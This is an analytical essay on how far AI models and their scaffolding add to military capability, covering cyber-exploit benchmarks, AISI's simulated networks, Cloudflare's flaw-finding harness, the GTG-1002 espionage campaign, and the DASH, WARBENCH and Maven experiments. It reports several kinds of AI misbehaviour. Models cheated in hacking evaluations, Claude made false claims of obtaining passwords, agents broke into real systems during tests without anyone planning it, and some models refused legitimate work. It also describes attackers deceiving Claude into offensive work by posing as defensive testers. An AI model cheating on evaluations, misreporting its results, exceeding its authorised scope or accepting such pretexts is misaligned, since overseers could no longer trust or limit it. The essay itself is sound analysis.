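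The 157 successes include only attacks through the flaw the researchers had chosen. Mythos usually got no credit for finding another way in, and counting those cases brings the total to 226. The stricter count makes sense for a benchmark of a particular skill, but an intelligence service would not care which flaw the model had used.

These results show that once a model has a decent harness, a better model can add far more than a better harness can, at least when the task is to write a difficult exploit. They do not show that scaffolding is unimportant, because every model had a harness of some kind. The gain also seems to come with ordinary commercial progress. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to write exploits, and the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. A government therefore could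 not control this skill without overseeing general development, because there is no separate stage at which the model learns to attack.

### The simulated company network

Besides writing an exploit, an intruder usually has to move through a network from one computer to the next, work out what each is for, and recover from dead ends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test these skills, with about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

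AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says an attempt of that size costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos was still making progress as it neared the limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

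A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from three to six is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a difference at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower represents an organisation with industrial control equipment, and no model had completed it before. In April, Mythos had not got past the site's ordinary office computers.

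OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Later in the year, the leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the best of them finished in 7 of 10 attempts, TechInformed reported. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gain from 22 to 28.5 steps is larger than it looks.

AISI adds little scaffolding to the models it tests. For its shorter hacking exercises, it uses what it calls a simple agent scaffold and allows only 2.5 million tokens. It says both choices lead it to underestimate what the models can do. It keeps them partly so that results stay comparable over time, and partly because recent models succeed so often without the token limit that the exercises can no longer distinguish between them. Even with the limit, Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six longest exercises, each of which would take an expert more than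 eight hours.

The network was much too easy to attack, though. The model started with access to it, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The network also lacked the defensive software that companies often have. The designers had built in a route to the goal, so the model could in effect rely on a solution existing. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

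### A harder network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on a network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence against hackers, helped review the design. Nobody deliberately put in a route for an attacker to follow. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through the network.

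On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. The table takes its run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its median times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
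|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is an even clearer model gain than the one between Opus and Mythos, and OpenAI had released Sol only a few months before Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, found a smaller improvement on its own set of attacks on real systems. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). The size of a model gain evidently depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the older model can do. If the older model cannot manage one step of a long attack, a moderate improvement in skill can raise the success rate from 0% to 100%.

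The models also built some of the scaffolding that people had previously built for them. Anthropic has described earlier experiments in which researchers gave six models a purpose-built toolkit called Incalmo and tested them on ten simulated networks. With the toolkit, all six at least partly succeeded in a simulation of the Equifax break-in, one of the costliest in history. In Zero Energy, the models received only the goal, and AISI's technical report describes them forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools.

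OpenAI uses a similar idea to define the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and it placed Astra at that level. A model can reach the level in two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The definition therefore treats needing little human input as part of what makes a model dangerous.

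The Zero Energy result does not prove that Astra could break into any company. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such requests. An error in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any login details. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was there to respond to an alarm, and AISI had switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

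But Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British companies on their own. AISI also thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person directing the agent could improve the results.

Testers also have to check how a model reached its goal. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Some ways of cheating would be just as useful to a real attacker, who doesn't have to take the intended route, but others rely on faults that exist only in the test.

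### Whether the workflow matters more than the model

Companies that use these models on real software often give the scaffolding much more credit. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the most detailed account. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, received early access to Mythos and used it to search more than fifty collections of its own code for flaws. It had started the previous year roughly as Anthropic did, by pointing an ordinary coding agent at some code and asking for flaws. The agent found some, but Cloudflare estimates that in a hundred thousand lines of code, a single session could usefully examine only about 0.1% of the places where a flaw might be. The model's working memory then filled up, and it began to lose earlier findings.

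False alarms were another problem. Cloudflare found that models asked to find flaws will report some whether or not there are any, usually with words like "possibly" or "in theory". Somebody has to read each report, which takes a lot of time when there are thousands. Mythos was noticeably better, partly because it often supplied a working demonstration of the flaw, but its reports still needed checking.

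Cloudflare therefore built a harness with eight stages. It gives each copy of the model one narrow question about one part of the code, and typically runs about fifty copies at once. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding and cannot add any of its own. Later stages return to neglected areas, merge duplicate reports, and check whether an outsider could reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers the check for outside access the most important stage. People still had to be careful with the output, because when Cloudflare let the model write its own repairs, a few fixed the flaw but quietly broke something else.

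Anthropic reported few false alarms largely because Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for errors in how programs handle memory, which a standard tool can confirm with near certainty. All 112 flaws that an earlier Claude model had reported in Firefox proved to be real. Cloudflare was interested in many other kinds of flaw and deliberately set its harness to report too much rather than too little. How much checking a task needs depends largely on whether a program can do the checking.

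Cloudflare also had a different aim from an attacker. A defender wants to find every flaw, because any that remain may let somebody in. Missing 99.9% of the code would be a serious failure for Cloudflare's security team, but perhaps no problem for an intelligence service that had already found a way into its target's network, since it may need only one. So the eight stages are better evidence about the scaffolding needed to defend a large organisation than to attack one.

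Cloudflare also ran other leading models in its harness. These models found a fair number of the same flaws as Mythos, but they typically described an interesting flaw and then stopped, whereas Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. This agrees with the ExploitBench results. A good harness seems to make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, but much less in building a difficult attack out of them.

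Sean O'Connor and Thomas Roccia, who write for the security training organisation SANS, make the strongest case for scaffolding. They argue in *Mythos* that the harness matters more than the model and that older models could already do most of what impressed people about Mythos. Their best evidence is a research paper from April 2026. By their account, *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* used a mid-range open-weight model in a purpose-built harness to find ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome, two of which Google confirmed as critical. If that is right, a model that anyone can download helped find flaws in some of the most carefully examined software in the world.

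O'Connor and Roccia had not used Mythos themselves, and the Chrome result is about finding flaws, which Cloudflare found other models also did well. They note that GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks and Mythos solved 157, and they say a bit more engineering would close that gap. They may be right about those two models, but they give no measurement, and the same engineering might also raise Mythos's score. Booz Allen's result with Claude Sonnet and an attack harness supports them more directly.

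O'Connor and Roccia concede that what changed with Mythos is "how little engineering it now takes". That may not matter much to an expert team that had already built a good harness, but everyone else can now do with a subscription what used to require specialists. Cloudflare even had Mythos help improve the harness it would run in.

Protecting the late stages of production, as Tabarrok recommends, would probably help a government little whichever side of this dispute is right. Those stages add little if the model matters most, and if the harness matters most, a rival can still get one, because Cloudflare has published the outline of its own and others give theirs away as free software. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months.

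### The GTG-1002 campaign

All of these were authorised tests. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a real campaign that it said was run largely by AI. The company had noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September, about seven months before it announced Mythos. It blamed a group it labelled GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

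Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Claude would normally refuse such work, so they also had to deceive it by saying it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive testing.

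The scaffolding was more substantial than in Anthropic's April tests, but a competent programming team could build it. The operators built a framework that divided an operation into small tasks, handed them to copies of Claude, and tracked progress over several days. They connected the model to standard security tools, most of them free, through a common interface for linking models to other software. Anthropic found little custom-made attack software and concluded that the group had put its effort into joining existing parts.

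The campaign succeeded against only a few of the thirty organisations, though that may be enough for espionage. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that defenders normally use to recognise an attacker. Without them, nobody else could confirm the story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had given a rate of thousands of requests per second when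 the true rate was often a few per second.

The figure of 80% to 90% deserves particular caution. If it counts actions, a model that makes thousands of small requests will always seem to have done nearly all the work, even if the person who picked the target made the most important choice. The figure also comes from a company with an interest in showing that its model is powerful and that it can catch people who abuse it. Still, Anthropic could see the requests directly, and admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing. The model probably did most of the routine work, but it is much less certain that the operators could have managed without their existing skills.

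*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' security team Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack on a company's network in which AI agents did work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker said during ransom negotiations that he had used leading AI models inside frameworks made for attacks. He had reason to exaggerate, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, but the description is close to that of GTG-1002. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that agents running models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, though no one had planned it.

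### What a military operation still needs

A military commander usually wants a specific effect on a specific target at a set time. This is much harder than espionage, where a spy who fails at one company can try another, and it requires abilities the tests have not covered.

An attacker must first get into the network, but in The Last Ones the model began inside it, and in Zero Energy the model began further inside than the test's designers intended. AISI, in a passage Mathur quotes, says a real attacker would have to "obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace any detection". Many important military networks have no connection to the internet, so a model in a data centre cannot reach them unless somebody finds a way in through a supplier, a radio link or a person with a key to the building. Intelligence services spend years gaining such access, and then have to keep it secret until a commander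 needs it.

Intelligence on a target includes knowing what its network is for. A model that discovers that a computer controls forty pumps may not be able to discover that a hospital depends on six of them, or that the opponent has a manual backup and will lose only ten minutes. This information may be on paper or in the heads of the people who work there. Skill at writing exploits can't replace this kind of secret context, which the staff officer in the first section also needed to rank forty sites.

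Timing is hard because the length of an attack is unpredictable. The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took over 15 hours, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. This spread doesn't matter for espionage, but it does if a radar network has to fail just before aircraft cross a border. A failure after the crossing is no help, and one many hours earlier may warn the enemy. The planners would have to finish the break-in well ahead of time, hide it, and keep a reliable way to trigger the effect. Better models may help make the trigger reliable. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit, and that for one V8 flaw Mythos produced an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones had depended on luck.

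None of the tests measured whether a model could control an attack's effects. A run in Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrator control, so the model never had to damage anything or avoid damaging something else. Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 shows why controlling the effects matters. The attack was well timed. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, it disabled modems that the Ukrainian armed forces used. But it also cut off customers in other countries and the remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. A state that wants to avoid such results has to test the attack on a copy of the target's equipment, have lawyers review it, and give someone the authority to stop it.

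An armed force also needs a model that reliably follows instructions. Mythos sometimes refused Cloudflare's legitimate requests, even though Cloudflare had a version without the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. It refused one piece of research, then agreed to the same work after an unrelated change to the project. A state with its own copy of a model could probably train away most of these refusals. A state that relies on a foreign company's service, as GTG-1002 did, has to keep deceiving the model, and the company can monitor the state's activity and close its account.

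Much of this remaining scaffolding is secret and hard to copy, as Tabarrok would expect. But the major military powers already have it, because their intelligence services were breaking into each other's networks long before language models existed. These services would gain most from the model itself, because it could do in a day what their experts do in a week and could work on many targets at once. A small state or criminal group with the same model would still lack the access, the intelligence on its targets and the people to direct an operation.

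## Planning air operations in the US Air Force's DASH experiments

Unlike a model attacking a computer, a model planning an air operation cannot find the information it needs or check whether it has succeeded. Somebody has to tell it which aircraft are available, what they carry and what the commander wants, and nobody can be sure a plan is good until a force has flown it. In April 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments on AI tools for this work. In the best-known result, one tool produced usable plans about twice as often as military personnel did, after its developers reworked the briefing for it.

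### What a course of action contains

A course of action is a proposed plan that specifies the forces, timing and routes for dealing with a military problem. Suppose a commander wants an enemy radar out of action before transport aircraft pass near it. The staff has to decide what to do about the radar, such as bombing or jamming it, and then find a suitable aircraft and weapon. A bomber may also need a tanker to refuel it, a jamming aircraft to protect it and a satellite to confirm the radar's position, all at the right time. A complete course of action includes this support, along with fuel and an estimate of the risk.

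A staff usually wants several such plans so that it has alternatives as the situation changes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, quotes an example from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs DASH. A bomber could approach its target from different directions, each with its own dangers and need for support.

Battle managers do this work during an operation. One of them, Captain Steven Mohan, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that he may need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, and that finding them all is very slow.

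The Air Force divides command work into 52 separate decisions using what it calls the Transformational Model, which is a method for describing decisions, not a trained network. Each of the three experiments in 2025 focused on one of these decisions.

### How the Air Force ran the experiments

In a typical DASH event, software teams have two weeks to build a tool and try it out with battle managers in a simulated battle. The teams come from private companies and from the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the Air Force unit in Las Vegas that hosts the events. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that companies could take part because the scenarios were unclassified. Keeping them unclassified meant that the organisers had to use approximations of real weapon data.

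| Experiment | Decision tested | Software teams | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | What can and should be done about a target or other object | 5 | Decisions seven times faster, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapon system suits a target | 7 | Answers in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Which complete course of action to propose | 7 | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

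DASH-1 used a before-and-after comparison. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. This measures uplift without random assignment, so some of the sevenfold improvement could have come from practice or from an easier second scenario.

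The developers also had a lot of help. During DASH-2 they tested their software in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to battle managers who told them what was wrong with it. Some companies ran through the simulation while airmen explained the problem to them. Mohan said this taught the companies to "speak the language" of the people who would use the tools.

### Fast plans and subtle errors in DASH-2

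One airman told DefenseScoop that matching weapons to a target took about ten minutes without AI. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the AI tools needed less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

The size of the speedup depends on what is counted. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the DASH team, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, so the AI finished its set about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and got a factor of 400. Ohlund's figure was 16. The three numbers may describe different tools or different parts of the work.

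Having so many plans is of doubtful benefit anyway. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent only ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one hour's output. The tools ranked their suggestions, so in practice an officer would look at the top few, and the quality of the ranking would matter much more than the number of plans.

Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true because people also make mistakes, though Henley gives no error rate for them. Even at the same error rate, software that produces far more plans leaves more faulty ones to catch. If 30% are faulty, a person who writes three plans leaves about one bad plan, while software that writes 300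 leaves 90.

The faults were also hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of the software picking a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks normal unless someone considers the weather. The general blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build in checks, and expected developers to correct such errors later.

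One company's experience suggests he may be right. Henley says that a single adjustment to its algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which would have removed at least two thirds of the errors. The wording suggests that this is an estimate made afterwards rather than the result of a second run with the corrected software.

### The 97% result in DASH-3

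DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to writing whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour for problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship drifting without power.

People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

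He also acknowledged the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, computer networks and jamming. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers put everyone under time pressure, and the unclassified systems and data differed from those the participants used at work. People forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, which a computer does not do.

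So the 48% is probably a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem. It may be a better estimate of how staffs would do in a real war, when they are tired, hurried and often facing new problems. A tool that stays accurate under those conditions would be valuable even if it had no advantage under normal ones.

The 97% figure warrants more caution, partly because it is the best result among up to seven tools, while the 48% is people's typical performance. Henley does not give the other tools' results, the number of plans or the names of the judges. A score of 97% could mean 32 good plans out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000, and the second would be much stronger evidence.

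The result also doesn't show that developers had solved the problem with the infrared weapon, because a tool could score well even if it handled clouds poorly. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead announced some of its effects by hand, such as a delay or a closed airfield.

### Preparing a 20-page briefing

People and software received the same briefing of roughly 20 pages. It included the commander's intent, a general statement of what the operation should achieve, and spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the 97% had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" so that its software could use them.

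Normalising data means putting it into one consistent form. For example, one spreadsheet might list ranges in nautical miles and another in kilometres, or two documents might use different names for the same aircraft. Translating a narrative could mean replacing an instruction to keep the tankers well back with a minimum distance that software can check. These steps don't improve the model itself, but they can prevent errors that would ruin an otherwise good plan.

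This work is scaffolding, and it supplies what the first section called context. Companies in DASH-2 had faced the same difficulty. They told DefenseScoop that they struggled to combine different sources in a common data layer, and each devised its own workaround. Some tools failed to recognise a particular message. Mohan took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its own data better, and one company asked the government to release sample data earlier.

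Converting 20 pages is manageable, but a real air campaign draws on far more documents, and many of them change hourly. Someone has to convert each update or write software that can do so reliably. Newer language models will probably take over part of this work, since they are good at reading untidy tables. Aschenbrenner's "onboarding problem" would then shrink, as he predicted. But if two documents give different ranges for the same missile and nothing in either shows which is right, a better model can only point out the conflict, and someone who knows the missile has to resolve it.

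A rival that stole the cleaned tables would learn something about American weapons, but it could not use the tables to plan its own operations because it flies different aircraft with different missiles. It would have to prepare its own data, which takes effort and organisation but no secret technique.

### The model's share of the result

DASH-3 compares a prepared system with people, so it does not measure scaffold gain, model gain or uplift. The system combined whatever model the company used with the code around it, cleaned data and advice given to its developers. The people had an hour to work from the original 20 pages.

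Three further tests would have shown much more, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports any of them. The organisers could have given the winning tool the original briefing, to see how much the preparation helped. They could have replaced the model and kept everything else the same. They could also have given the battle managers the cleaned tables, since they might have forgotten less if the information had been easier to find.

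The Air Force has not named the companies, and it is unclear what models their tools contained. Henley mentions language models as a possible source of hallucinations, so some of the tools probably used one. But conventional software can calculate routes and fuel, and a tool might use a language model only to read the briefing and explain the answer. In that case, the 97% would be largely due to conventional software.

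The result therefore supports Tabarrok less than it first seems to. Ohlund evidently thought the preparation mattered, but the winning company may also have had the best model, and one team's success is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Models given only a written scenario

Researchers outside the armed forces usually do the opposite and give a model only a written description. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each model had to recommend what to do, and received a decision score from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of its own forces. A separate compliance score measured the share of legal constraints that its recommendations respected.

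Here are the results for five of the models. Each decision score is an average of Li and colleagues' figures for four types of terrain, weighted by the number of scenarios in each.

| Model | Average decision score | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 0.71 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
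| Llama-3.2-3B (small, open-weight) | 0.17 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every model gets the same text, so the differences between rows come from the models. DASH's results cannot isolate that effect. The gap between the best commercial model and a large open-weight one is fairly small, but the gap between either of them and a model small enough for a laptop is very large. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to make them run faster, the legal compliance of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

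Even the best models did worse on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 when the two sides were about equal in strength and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other. The pattern of refusals made no military sense. The commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region. A staff that depended on a commercial model might find that the model refused to help plan for some wars.

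The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest, because three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also acted as judges and marked their own answers as well as the others'. The judges had to follow checklists written by experts in military law, which limits favouritism but may not remove it. A score of 0.84 also doesn't mean that 84% of the plans would have worked, so it isn't comparable with the 97% from DASH-3.

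WARBENCH also involved more preparation than its plain format suggests. Li and colleagues gathered facts from several historical databases, used another model to help resolve conflicting accounts, arranged the material under standard wargaming headings and had experts review it. The company in DASH-3 did roughly the same for its tool. Li and colleagues also removed between 20% and 80% of the sentences from each scenario, and they report that performance fell catastrophically. This directly tests how much context matters, because the models stayed the same and only the information changed.

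A single written answer cannot show how a model behaves as a conflict develops. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 multi-turn crisis simulations with three models, since superseded. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian harm rose as the crises went on.

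Drinkall tested models as their developers supplied them and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. An adapted system could check the model's plans against a list of protected sites and reject any that would strike one. Scaffolding can therefore restrain a model as well as make it more capable, and text-only tests measure neither effect.

### From one step to a working system

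Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took the same time, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by less than 8%. Errors can also accumulate. If software did every step correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. People can catch mistakes between steps, but checking uses up some of the time the software saved.

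Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use. The Air Force intends them as small components of a larger command system. The developers had built their DASH-2 tools in two weeks, but approval to connect new software to classified networks and data can take months.

In May 2026 the Air Force tried joining some of the steps in an experiment called MASH, the M standing for "Multi". *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) describes how the experiment linked the three decisions from the previous year, so that software proposed actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out and then added the necessary support. Different companies' tools handled these decisions, so the Air Force Research Laboratory had to write an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between the tools along with shared definitions of what the data mean.

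Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task but could finish five or six in that time with the software. The laboratory's Elizabeth Frost reported that the number and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week, as developers acted on the battle managers' criticism. The improvement seems to come from better scaffolding, although the battle managers had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and gave no figure for viable plans.

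Another DASH followed in July. Henley, in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, reports that its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through, but gives no results for speed or accuracy. According to the same article, the set-up was still unclassified, though its designers meant it to move to classified networks. The government owns the orchestrator and can replace one company's tool with another's, which is close to the arrangement Tabarrok expects.

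## Selecting targets with the Maven Smart System

The tools in the DASH experiments were unclassified prototypes. The US armed forces choose real targets from secret data using a much larger system, the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts keep up with drone footage. Its main builder is Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources. Anthropic's model Claude was added late, so we can roughly judge what Maven could do without it.

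### From a drone picture to a strike

Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher stopping under trees outside a town. The video is one of many feeds into Maven. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS. The sources relevant to a strike include video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and many use formats that other systems cannot easily read. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said they spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

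A computer-vision model, a network trained to recognise particular objects in images, then examines the video. It is not a language model. It draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The main benefit is that people no longer have to look at everything. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

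The launcher now appears on a shared map, along with friendly forces and the civilian population. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed Maven, adds that the system limits what each user can see by role and clearance, so that allies can use it too. When an officer selects the launcher, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The officer can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, and neither the ranking nor the comparison requires a language model.

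Palantir connects the language model through a harness, a separate layer of software that gives it documents and tools. The officer might ask in plain English what else has moved near the launcher this week. Sean Batir was Maven's technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government. He said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of a BBC report, describes models that helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

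The strike still needs approval. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in this step, and Palantir insists that people select and approve the targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The officer can then order the strike from the same screen, watch the result through the drone's camera and record the damage. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand. By September the estimate was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

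A person's approval means less if software has already decided what the evidence shows. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models would have this effect. Suppose radar measures a truck at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures one at 38. An agent could conclude that these are the same truck and put one on the map. The officer who later approves a strike would see the map but not the agent's decision to combine the readings. An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture in a second, but would need much longer to retrace an agent's decisions about which sensors to consult and which to believe. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents, so the paper warns about how Maven could develop and does not show how it works now.

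### What it took to build

Probasco calls the development of Maven "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Much of it took place in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon that began in 2020. At least 21 software companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. They worked in 90-day cycles, each timed to end in an exercise that tested the latest version. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers and went with them on deployments abroad. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss.

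The soldiers also had to learn when not to trust the system. They noticed that one algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. When accuracy dropped, they sometimes switched algorithms off. This kind of training counts as integration, as described in the first section, and a force that only bought the software would not have it.

The published funding figures are contract ceilings and budget requests, not amounts spent. The Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system together. The number of users is less certain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But Palantir's technology chief,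 Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, which is hard to reconcile with such fast growth.

Even a finished model needed secure software and cloud hosting before it could join this system. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, which ran these services. Fortune (2026) compares the model to a new warplane and the companies' work to "radios and runways".

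### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. Probasco reports that the corps' targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 and that many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. On these figures, Maven reduced the staff needed by a factor of about 100.

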